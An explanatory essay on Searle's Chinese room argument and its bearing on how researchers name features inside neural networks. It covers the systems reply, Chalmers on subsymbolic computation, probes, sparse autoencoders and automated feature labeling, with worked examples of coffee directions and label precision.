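# The Chinese room argument and the naming of parts inside neural networks

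## What is the Chinese room argument, and what has it to do with naming parts of a network?

The Chinese room argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind that a computer could not understand language simply by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 27 commentaries. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese gives perfect Chinese answers by following instructions for matching shapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* calls it probably the most widely discussed philosophical argument in cognitive science since the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether it can pass for a human in written conversation.

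The argument bears on how researchers name parts of neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots. They find a part that becomes active on certain inputs and give it a human word, such as "coffee", "deception" or "Texas". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond single words and presents a method for turning a network's internal numbers into English descriptions. Searle held that the symbols in a computer mean something only to the people who write and read them. If that holds for networks too, the label "coffee" may describe only how researchers read the network, not what is in it.

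### The room

Searle's immediate target was a family of programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues built at Yale in the 1970s. The programs answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the stories didn't state. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people will say no, because they know how restaurants work. Schank's programs could give the same answer by using stored information about restaurants, which Schank called a script.

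Enthusiasts drew two conclusions from such programs, and Searle attacks both (he is careful not to pin them on Schank himself):

1. The machine literally understands the story and provides the answers to the questions.
2. The workings of the machine and its program explain how people manage to follow such a story and answer questions on it.

Searle calls this position "strong AI". He does not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are a useful tool for studying the mind.

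To test the claims, he imagines doing the computer's job himself. He is locked in a room and reads no Chinese. He is not even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. People outside hand him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. The rules are "formal", which means only that he can identify each symbol entirely by its shape. A third batch comes with English instructions for relating its symbols to the first two batches, which also tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native Chinese speaker's.

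The same people also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those too. Someone reading his answers from outside would find them equally good in both languages. But he knows that the English story is about a man and a hamburger, while in Chinese he knows only which squiggle follows which.

The people outside the room have names for everything they pass in, a detail that retellings usually omit. They call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call what comes back "answers to the questions", and the English rules "the program". The man inside doesn't know these names and doesn't need them. If the people outside began calling the story "a recipe", he would still hand back exactly the same shapes.

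The third batch does play a different part in the procedure from the others, though, because it sets off a reply. An observer who knows no Chinese could work this out by watching for long enough, and might well choose the word "questions" unprompted. The same observer would find it much harder to discover that the questions are about a hamburger. So part of what the outsiders' word conveys matches a role that anyone can see in the room, but the subject matter seems to come from the outsiders.

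### The argument in premises

Searle flatly rejects the first claim. He has everything a program could give him and still understands nothing of the Chinese stories, and a computer running the same program has nothing more than he has. He concludes that the computer has no understanding at all, not even the partial kind he has of German. He is more guarded about the second claim. He argues that the program cannot be sufficient for understanding, because it runs in the room without producing any. He leaves open the empirical possibility that programs contribute something to human understanding, but says nobody has given the slightest reason to believe that they do.

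The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short version of the argument against the first claim. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that would make anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version, which needs two terms from linguistics. *Syntax* is the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them. *Semantics* is what the symbols mean. The argument then goes:

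1. Programs are purely formal: they consist of syntax.
2. Human minds have mental contents: they have semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The thought experiment is meant to support premise 3. A logician who invents an artificial language, for example, lists the symbols and lays down rules for combining them, but must then say separately what the symbols stand for, because nobody can work that out from the rules alone.

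Searle concludes only that nothing could think *solely* because it runs a certain program. This is narrower than the argument's reputation suggests. He thinks that machines can think, since brains are machines and brains think, and he even allows that something with a quite different chemistry might do it. Critics have mostly attacked the inference from the man's lack of understanding to the whole room's, or the assumption that a running computer is nothing more than syntax.

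Premise 2 relies on the notion of *intentionality*, the property of being about something. The belief that it is raining is about rain, while undirected anxiety is about nothing in particular. Searle says a belief has original intentionality, meaning that it has this property in its own right. The written sentence "it is raining" has only derived intentionality, because it is about rain only if people read it that way. A feature is *observer-relative* if a thing has it only because someone uses or interprets the thing in a certain way. For Searle, what a computer's states mean is observer-relative too. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" and the machine prints "4", the "4" means four only because the person at the keyboard interprets it that way.

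Searle makes this point most sharply in a passage about stomachs. He says that at some level of description a stomach processes information, taking in food and putting out something else, yet nobody thinks it understands anything. He rejects the objection that the Chinese symbols, unlike food, really are information. They are not information to the man in the room, he says. The information is "solely in the eyes of the programmers and the interpreters", who could also treat the stomach's input and output as information if they wished.

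The thought experiment does not fully support that remark. If it works, it shows that the man does not know what the symbols are about. Showing that they are about nothing until somebody interprets them would take a further premise. A courier may carry a letter in a language he cannot read, and the letter is still about something. Searle would say that this is because its writer and its reader understand it, and for letters he is surely right. Whether every state inside a machine also gets its meaning from people who understand it is a separate question, and the naming of network parts depends mostly on the answer.

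### What a neural network is

Unlike the programs Schank's team wrote, a neural network is not written by hand. It is a large collection of simple *units* with connections between them, and each connection has a *weight*, a number that may be positive or negative. For a given input, every unit takes on a number called its *activation*. In the basic step, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes it, a unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, then adds up the results. If two units with activations 3 and 1 feed into a third through weights of 0.5 and −1, the third gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Usually the unit then adjusts this sum, for example by setting it to zero if it falls below some threshold. Units are arranged in *layers*. Numbers enter at the input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers, and leave at the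 output layer. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a score for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next.

The weights start out random, and *training* adjusts them. The training procedure feeds the network an example, compares its output with the desired output, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. It then repeats this with the next example, hundreds of thousands of times or more. The trained network may do its task well, even though no engineer decided what any particular hidden unit was for. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that the strategies such a model learns in training are "inscrutable" to its own developers.

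The programmers outside Searle's room could hardly be wrong that the second batch was a story, because they had chosen a story and passed it in. Researchers who call part of a trained network "coffee" name it only after training, without knowing beforehand what it represents, so the name is a guess that may turn out false.

### Calling a direction "coffee"

The parts that researchers name often involve more than one unit. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, a *vector*, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit. Many researchers think the important things in this space are *directions*.

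In a layer with three units, "a cup with coffee" might produce the activations (3, 4, 2) and "a cup without coffee" might produce (0, 0, 2). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (3, 4, 0). *Proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) discusses this subtraction, which it credits to the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, as a way of finding how a network represents coffee. The vector (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0).

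Someone who calls this direction "coffee" is predicting that the layer's activations will extend far along it when the text is about coffee, and hardly at all when it isn't. We calculate how far by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The result is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 5 for the cup with coffee and 0 for the cup without.

The original vector also comes apart neatly into two pieces:

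(3, 4, 2) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1)

A researcher might call the direction (0, 0, 1) "cup". More generally, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), restating earlier work, treats a layer's activations as a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one *feature* and each x is how strongly that feature is present. Chris Olah, who wrote the passage, adds that he is "not at all confident" that any of the field's current definitions will last.

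Researchers can also use this arithmetic to intervene in the network, which they call *steering*. Subtracting 5 times the coffee direction from (3, 4, 2) leaves (0, 0, 2), the same vector that "a cup without coffee" produced. Every later layer that works from these three numbers will then do what it would have done if the text had not mentioned coffee.

None of these calculations used the word "coffee". Renaming the direction "breakfast", or giving it a serial number, would not change any figure, just as the man's answers stay the same whatever the people outside the room call his batches. Removing the direction itself does change the output.

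Smolensky also noted that the subtraction gives a different result if it starts with coffee in a can, on a tree or in a man instead of in a cup. The units in his example stand for things like hot liquid, a burnt odor, and brown liquid touching porcelain, and coffee on a tree has none of those. If the tree version were (0, 3, 4), its direction would be (0, 0.6, 0.8), and its overlap with the cup version would be 0.48, where 1 would mean that the two directions were identical. Smolensky thought the various coffee vectors have a family resemblance, close enough for them to function similarly in the network. That seems sensible, but it means that "the coffee direction" may be a convenient name for a cluster of similar vectors.

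Real cases are much like the toy one, only larger. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines features in Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that anyone can download. The features came from *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large learned set, here about 32,000 per layer. Another language model had written a label for each feature. The label "mentions of coffee and related terms" fit its feature, which was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers turned that feature up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee, where it had earlier written about margaritas. Another feature had nearly the same label, "references to coffee", but the label didn't fit, because the feature was active on the letters "coff" wherever they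 occurred, including in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket".

### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who argue over whether a network "really" has the concept of coffee may be arguing about any of these:

- Does the network understand what it takes in and puts out?
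- Does this part of the network carry this meaning?
- Does the label explain anything about what the network does?

Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others. An old thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room warms up. Searle says that thermostats understand nothing, and few people would disagree. Yet "temperature" is a better label for the bend of the strip than "time of day", and it helps explain why the heating comes on. Conversely, suppose a neuroscientist finds a cell in a woman's brain and calls it her coffee cell, when in fact it is active on any burnt smell. The name is wrong even though she understands the word "coffee" perfectly well.

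A part may also fit its label without explaining anything the model does. For example, a direction in some layer may line up reliably with coffee in the text while no later part of the network uses it, so removing it leaves the output unchanged. Ronge and colleagues guard against this with a two-part test from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active when instances of the concept appear in the input, and if manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the model's prediction. The better of their two coffee features does fairly well on this test.

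That does not answer Searle. Experiments can show that "coffee" fits a feature better than "words with *coff* in them". They leave open the philosophical question of whether the better label names something the feature would be about even if nobody ever looked, or is only the most accurate way for English speakers to sort its behavior. A follower of Searle can accept every measurement in the coffee study and still hold that readers supply all the meaning.

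Labels might explain something even where, on Searle's account, there is no meaning inside. If someone asks why a certain shape came out of the room, one could cite the rule that the man followed. One could also say that the customer in the story left a large tip, and that the question was whether he ate his hamburger. Only the second reply explains why the answers are right in story after story, and it relies entirely on the outsiders' vocabulary. Searle could object that it really explains what the programmers did, since they wrote the rules with hamburgers in mind. That objection is harder to make for a trained network, because nobody wrote its weights with a concept such as coffee in mind, unless one counts all the people whose writing went into the training data.

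## Does the argument apply to a neural network, which has no rulebook of symbols?

Searle had hand-written programs in mind. A trained network seems to escape his argument, because nobody writes down what its parts mean and none of them has to be a symbol. Whether these differences matter depends on what, if anything, prevents the room from understanding Chinese. The oldest objection is that nothing does, and that Searle looked for the understanding in the wrong place.

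### The whole room

This objection, called the *systems reply*, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. He is only one part of the system, which also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols.

Searle answers by having the man memorize everything. He does the calculations in his head and can even work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

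Searle concludes too quickly that if a man who has memorized the rulebook doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in him does. The man may contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle considered this possibility and replied that the two are nothing alike, since the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers and the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and the dispute is about whether passing is enough. That is a fair objection to anyone who offers the systems reply as a proof. But Searle assumes his conclusion too, because he treats what the man knows about Chinese as what the Chinese system knows.

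Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that the man's ignorance is poor evidence that nothing in the room understands Chinese. In 1948 Turing described a chess program written in ordinary language, which a person could follow without knowing how to play. If she memorized it and beat a decent player by post, she might not know that there was a game, but it would be odd to deny that something in the arrangement played chess. In 1984 the philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. Each would wrongly find it implausible that together they understood English.

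### Water pipes and a gym full of men

Another early reply involves an imagined program that is closer to a neural network. The program simulates the firing of every neuron in a native Chinese speaker's brain while she answers questions about a story. According to this reply, if we deny that the machine understands, we also have to deny that she does.

Searle first says that this is an odd reply for a believer in strong AI to make, because the appeal of strong AI was that one could explain the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then imagines the man operating a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese characters arrive, the man looks up in an English rulebook which valves to turn, and the right answer eventually comes out of the pipes. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the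 man could again do it all in his imagination. The simulation copies the pattern of the firings, which Searle calls their "formal shadow", but leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states.

A language model copies a brain much more loosely than the pipes do, so anyone convinced by the pipe example should be at least as doubtful that a language model understands language. I doubt that the example should convince many people, though. The man only turns valves, so we shouldn't expect him to learn Chinese, and nobody has reliable intuitions about plumbing on the scale of a brain.

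Neural networks were popular again by 1990, when Searle applied his argument to them in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* with a thought experiment called the *Chinese gym*. In a hall full of men, each man does the arithmetic of one unit and calls out the result to the next row. Together they produce correct answers to Chinese questions, although they speak only English. Searle adds that the hall as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean.

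The idea predates Searle's version. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

Searle also argued that the man in the room could do the gym's work alone. A single processor can compute, one step at a time, anything that many units can compute at once, and most networks in 1990 ran on ordinary computers anyway.

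A neural network does have a rulebook, which consists of a long list of weights and instructions for multiplying and adding. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights and uses nearly all of them for each piece of a word it writes. A man working by hand at one multiplication a second would need about 250 years per piece, and he would learn no Chinese by doing it. If his ignorance is a reason to deny that Schank's programs understand language, it is also a reason to deny that Llama does. The philosopher B. J. Copeland argued in *The curious case of the Chinese gym* (1993) that Searle's attack on networks fails, but he also rejected the original argument.

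### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue of *Scientific American*. In *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990), they agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They object to his premise that syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it. It may be true, they say, but Searle can't claim to know it, and it already carries most of the weight of his conclusion. They offer a parallel argument:

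1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it.

A critic could have put this argument to James Clerk Maxwell in the 1860s, soon after he proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic supports premise 3 with an experiment in which a man waves a magnet in a dark room. If Maxwell is right, the critic argues, the magnet's waves should make the room luminous, but it stays pitch black. Maxwell was right, and the room looks dark because the man waves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce waves that human eyes can detect.

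No person in the gym understands Chinese, but the Churchlands point out that "no neuron in my brain understands English" either. They calculate that a gym on the scale of a brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. If someone did build one that faithfully copied every pathway in the brain, the Churchlands would presume that it could think.

Searle thought the analogy with light failed. Physics explains light causally, in terms of electromagnetic waves, whereas symbols, considered purely as symbols, have no power except to bring about the next step of the program. People can also interpret the symbols however they like. Searle, in the room, might decide that they stand for chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window might take them for stock-market predictions. He asks which of these meanings the system is supposed to give off.

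The question bears directly on labels, but Searle makes reinterpreting the symbols sound easier than it is. The woman could write a codebook that turns yesterday's Chinese answers into stock predictions, but she would have to add to it whenever a new answer came out. A reader of Chinese could understand the new answers without any such additions. This is a real difference between the two readings, whether or not it shows that the symbols have a meaning of their own.

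The luminous room shows that a feeling of impossibility is weak evidence when it comes from an example on the wrong scale and from people who have no theory of the thing in question. This applies to the gym and the pipes, and to a lesser extent to the original room. But the luminous room gives no positive reason to think that any of them understands. Maxwell's proposal was accepted because light and electromagnetic waves turned out to share their properties in detail, and nobody has found a comparable match between computation and meaning.

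### Chalmers: meaning a level up

In *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (1992), the philosopher David Chalmers argues more carefully that networks differ from classical programs. He distinguishes two things that are both called "symbols". *Computational tokens* are the basic items that a program manipulates. *Representations* are the items that carry meaning, though Chalmers says that this means, to begin with, only that we interpret them.

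In a classical program, tokens and representations are the same items. A program in LISP, a language popular in early AI, might manipulate the token ELEPHANT, which also represents elephants. In a typical network, the tokens are single units and connections, each with a number attached, while the representation of an elephant, if there is one, is a pattern of activations across many units. Chalmers calls such systems *subsymbolic* because "the level of computation falls below the level of representation". But he counts a neural network as symbolic if it devotes a single unit to each concept.

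Chalmers then asks what could give either kind of item a meaning. He takes Searle to mean the kind of content a brain would keep even in a vat, cut off from the world. Connecting the program to cameras and limbs therefore can't supply it, so it must come from something inside the system. But the symbol ELEPHANT has nothing relevant inside it. The programmer could have called it APPLE throughout, and the program would run exactly as before. Chalmers thinks this intuition gives Searle's argument its force.

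Unlike the name of a symbol, a pattern across units has parts that affect the computation. Swapping the names of the elephant and dog tokens throughout a LISP program changes nothing, but swapping the elephant and dog patterns in a network stops it from working properly. Adjusting the weights to compensate interferes with all the other representations. Similar things have similar patterns, which is also why a network can respond sensibly to an animal it has never encountered.

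Each unit in a network pattern has its own effects on what happens next. The symbol ELEPHANT is also a pattern, since the computer stores it as a string of bits, but Chalmers argues that the computer always uses those bits together and that any other string would work just as well.

Chalmers concludes that Searle's argument doesn't work against neural networks. It shows that single units mean nothing, which the designers of these networks never disputed, but it fails for patterns because they aren't blank tokens. If Searle insists that no system made up entirely of rule-following can have content, Chalmers replies that this would also rule out the brain, where each neuron fires according to physical laws that don't depend on meaning. He proposes the narrower principle that following rules for handling certain items is never enough to give *those same items* a meaning. That would count against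 LISP tokens and the Chinese characters in the room, but not against brains or networks.

### Does this escape Searle?

The argument applies only partly to a neural network. Searle's claim was that rules alone don't suffice for content. The brain is a counterexample to a stronger claim, that nothing instantiating a formal pattern can have content. In 1990 Searle wrote that the brain instantiates a formal pattern and also causes mental events through its particular biochemistry. The fact that brains have content therefore doesn't show whether the pattern or the biochemistry is responsible.

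Chalmers's swap also proves less than it seems to. If we exchange the first and third units in the three-unit layer from the coffee example and move all their connections with them, the network's output does not change, but the coffee direction changes from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 0.8, 0.6). The particular numbers are therefore about as arbitrary as the name ELEPHANT. Chalmers's swap disrupts the network because it changes two patterns but not the rest.

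The relations between patterns survive the exchange. The direction for coffee on a tree changes from (0, 0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6, 0), but its overlap with the direction for coffee in a cup is still 0.48. So if patterns have content of their own, it probably comes from how they relate to one another and what they do in the network. Chalmers considers the same defense for classical programs, where a token would get its content from its interactions with other tokens, and calls it their most promising reply. Once both sides rely on this defense, ELEPHANT and an elephant pattern differ mostly in degree, because the pattern has far more structure that could give it content.

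I think Chalmers removes one good reason for saying that nothing in a computer could mean anything, namely that its symbols are blank and interchangeable. He doesn't explain what would make a pattern be *about* elephants, and he says that how semantics could emerge from syntax is "a mystery" for both networks and brains. In *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence* (1994), Diane Law similarly argues that none of the standard replies successfully defends symbolic AI against Searle's argument, but that systems built more like brains might overcome it.

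### Which patterns count?

If Chalmers is right about where meaning would be, labels such as "coffee" belong to patterns. But a network's program lists only units and weights, and nothing in it marks which patterns count as items. Classical programs don't have this difficulty. People can argue about what ELEPHANT means, but it is clearly an item in the program because the programmer typed it in.

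The activations for "a cup with coffee" were (3, 4, 2), which split neatly into a coffee part and a cup part. But it is just as true that

(3, 4, 2) = 2 × (1, 2, 1) + 1 × (1, 0, 0)

and no English word suggests itself for either of these directions. The next layer works from the three numbers and gives the same result however we choose to split them up. So a researcher makes two decisions, first that a certain pattern is an item and then what to call it, and a follower of Searle can say of both that they are in the eye of the observer.

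However, some choices describe the network better than others. Suppose a unit in the next layer has incoming weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. It will receive 5 for the cup with coffee and 0 for the cup without, so the network uses the coffee direction, whatever anyone calls it. If the weights were 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, the unit would receive 6 and 1, and it would be responding to a mixture. Researchers can therefore be right or wrong about which patterns the network uses, even before they name them.

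Sparse autoencoders make the choice of items easy to overlook. They give each feature its own unit, which produces a tidy list much like the tokens in a LISP program, but the original network doesn't compute with that list.

Chalmers says that a system is truly subsymbolic only if nobody can redescribe it as carrying out a symbolic computation at a higher level. If researchers could describe a network completely in terms of labeled features and the rules connecting them, the network would fail that condition, and Searle's argument would apply to it again. On this view, translating a network into symbols would weaken the case that its patterns mean anything by themselves.

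### What would count as evidence now?

The same disagreements run through the current dispute over whether language models understand, though people in it often want different kinds of evidence.

In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), the writer Andy Masley judges thinking and understanding mainly by what a system can do. He argues that they mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, it is only in the sense of making information available to many parts of a system at once. He doesn't claim that models have experiences. In his view, people who deny that AI can "really think" usually infer that it will never discover anything or reason through an unfamiliar case. Performance on unfamiliar cases is therefore the natural evidence for his side.

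Searle could accept every such result, since the room could presumably answer unfamiliar questions too. He and Masley disagree instead about whether understanding requires consciousness. Searle's later work ties the two closely together.

Masley also has a sensible rule for when to use human words for machines. Nobody minds saying that a forklift "lifts" things. Using a human word is misleading if it implies abilities the machine lacks, and avoiding the word is misleading if that implies the machine lacks abilities it has. One could apply this rule to the labels given to features in a neural network. "Deception" would then be a bad name for a feature if it led readers to expect far more than the feature does.

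The linguist Emily Bender would start by asking for definitions. She co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that handle linguistic forms without access to meaning. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that "intelligence" is too poorly defined to build on. She complains that researchers have treated huge datasets, or collections of varied tasks, as proof of general "natural language understanding". By her standards, good evidence would concern a specific system and a clearly defined task, with test data that the developers hadn't used. Even a strong result would support a claim only about that task, not about understanding in general.

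This is a useful discipline, and it applies equally to a label based on a few examples. But Bender also says that the systems people call AI are separate and purpose-built. That description fits a protein-folding program much better than a language model that translates, writes code and answers questions about both.

Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, proposes a test that falls between these positions because it requires more than correct answers but not consciousness. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), he equates understanding with reliably having a consistent model of the world, and he judges that the models of that time fell short.

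In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), Chang-Eop Kim thinks the Chinese room persuades people largely because of how they picture the machinery. They imagine a man with a fixed book that somebody else wrote, full of symbols with no systematic relations to one another. The man also can't tell what he is working on, so a question about emotions is no different to him from one about geography. Kim argues that language models differ from this picture in both respects. Training gives them internal patterns that reflect relations in the world, and they can sometimes report a concept that an experimenter has planted in their activations, though even the best model did this only about 20% of the time.

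Kim proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether models understand with three questions: how well a system's internal states capture the structure of the world, how much access it has to those states, and whether it has experiences. Evidence from inside the network can bear on the first two. Kim leaves the third open and doesn't conclude that models understand.

The contrast with the room is less sharp than Kim suggests. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, so a man working through them would also have a fixed book, though nobody wrote it. Kim also rates the room close to zero for capturing the structure of the world, which is hard to believe when the room contains one of Schank's restaurant scripts. If the room captures a good deal of structure and the man still understands nothing, Searle's example is a bigger problem for Kim's first measure than Kim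 acknowledges.

Kim considers looking inside a machine one of the best ways to find evidence of understanding, whereas Searle thought it would remove such evidence. He granted in 1980 that we would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a human being, but said we would stop as soon as we learned that it was running a formal program.

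## How do parts of a network get their names, and what can a name wrongly suggest?

Researchers name parts of a network in two main ways. Some choose a concept first and search the activations for it. Others let an algorithm divide the activations into features, then look for words to describe them.

### Probes: the name comes first

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer distinguishes texts about coffee from other texts. She sorts some examples into two piles, runs the network on all of them and records the layer's activations. Then she trains the probe to reproduce her sorting, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The simplest kind of probe computes

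p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the activation vector, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and p is the estimated probability that the text is about coffee. The dot stands for the multiply-and-add calculation from the coffee example. In that example's three-unit layer, a probe with w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = −2.5 would give 0.92 for the cup with coffee and 0.08 for the cup without.

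If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain something that distinguishes the two piles. That something may not be coffee, depending on how she made the piles. If all her coffee texts mention a hot drink and none of the others do, a probe that detects hot drinks would score just as well, and she would still call it a coffee probe.

Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks. Researchers tested whether they could read properties such as a word's grammatical category or a sentence's length from a network's activations, and they built a long catalog of the information present there. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions too quickly from the presence of information, because the rest of the network may not use it.

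Probes also can't find anything that nobody thought to look for. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give this as a reason researchers have turned to methods that don't start from a fixed list of concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders: the features come first

The obvious alternative is to check which inputs make each unit *fire*, meaning its activation rises above zero. Researchers did this by hand in the mid-2010s and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many units fire on several unrelated things. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to networks representing far more concepts than they have units and storing each concept as a combination of units. If so, a single unit often has no simple name.

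Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the mixing. An ordinary autoencoder is trained to rebuild its input after passing it through a narrow layer. A sparse autoencoder does the same with a middle layer much wider than its input, but training discourages more than a few of that layer's units from being active at once. One built for Llama 3.1 8B turns the 4,096 activations of a layer into about 32,000 features, nearly all of them zero for any given input.

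Given an activation vector x, the autoencoder first works out how active each feature i is:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights and bᵢ a learned constant. It then rebuilds the vector from the features:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

Each d is the direction of one feature, usually with its length fixed at 1, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of inputs:

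‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the total activation multiplied by a weight λ that the researchers set. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a cap on the number of features that can be active at once.

With one feature for coffee, one for cup, and c = 0, activations of 5 and 2 reconstruct the vector (3, 4, 2) perfectly, and the penalty is 7λ. People name the first feature "coffee" only afterwards, when they look at what it fires on.

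The procedure doesn't reliably produce features that match the words people would choose, either. Suppose the autoencoder has room for only two features and is trained only on the two cup texts. Separate features for coffee and cup give a penalty of 7λ for the cup with coffee and 2λ for the cup without, a total of 9λ. But one feature could point along (3, 4, 2), which has a length of about 5.4, and fire only for the cup with coffee, while another fires only for the cup without. These features also rebuild both vectors perfectly, and their total penalty is only 7.4λ, so training favors them. A person would probably call the second feature "cup", although it doesn't fire when the cup has coffee in it. If coffee also turned up in cans, flasks and spills, having a separate coffee feature could give a lower penalty. The features that training produces therefore depend partly on what tends to occur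 together in the texts, and on how many features the autoencoder has room for.

Whether the combined direction for a cup with coffee is a feature depends on the definition, and researchers use several. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls the notion "central yet elusive". It defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which can't be separated into simpler factors, and compares them to the cells of an organism. By that definition the combined direction is not a feature, because it splits into coffee and cup. Ronge and colleagues use the word for any unit in the wide layer of a sparse autoencoder, so the combined direction is a feature by their definition. In looser usage, a feature is a property of the input, such as being about coffee, whether or not the network represents it.

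The autoencoder definition is the easiest to apply, since anyone can check whether a unit exists. But by this definition, the designers of an autoencoder decide how many features it has. A reader who hears that researchers found "a coffee feature" will probably assume much more than that a unit exists.

### Automated labeling

Across its 32 layers, Llama 3.1 8B has about a million such features to name, so researchers have language models write the labels. Feldhus and Kopf trace the standard method to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 of the units they considered in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Researchers have since extended it to the features of sparse autoencoders. It works as follows:

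1. Run the network on a large collection of text and pick out the passages that excite the feature most.
2. Show these passages to a language model and ask for a short description, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s".
3. Give a language model the description and some other passages, and ask it to predict how strongly the feature fires on each word.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

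The correlation is the label's score, and in the 2023 work only about 1,000 units reached 0.8. Feldhus and Kopf point out that even a high score may not mean a good description, because the predicting model is itself opaque and may be good at guessing patterns from a mediocre one. Ronge and colleagues add that the descriptions depend entirely on which texts activate a feature, not on what the feature does to the network's output.

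*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure. A language model is given the passages that activate a feature, along with the labels under which an earlier search found it, and proposes a concise new name. The researchers discard candidates that respond mostly to formatting, and keep a name only as long as the activations and later checks support it. Showing the model the earlier labels may still bias it towards repeating them.

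Describing a feature from its strongest cases can go badly wrong, as an invented example shows. A researcher runs a network on 10,000 snippets of text, of which 100 are about coffee:

| | About coffee | Not about coffee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Feature is silent | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |

The 20 snippets that activate the feature most are all about coffee, so the language model labels it "coffee". The feature fires on 80 of the 100 coffee snippets, so its *recall* is 80%. But it fires on 200 snippets in all, so its *precision*, the share of its firings that are about coffee, is only 40%, and most of the text it fires on is about something else.

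Accuracy could hide this, because the feature is silent on 98% of the snippets. If we use the label to predict whether the feature will fire, we are right about 98.6% of them, only slightly better than if we always predicted silence. The correlation between prediction and outcome, counting the feature as either firing or silent on each snippet, is 0.56.

Suppose that 70 of the other 120 snippets are about tea, and that the whole collection contains 80 snippets about tea. The label "coffee or tea" would have a precision of 75% and a recall of 83%, both higher than for "coffee". But the language model had no chance of finding this label, because it was given no snippets about tea.

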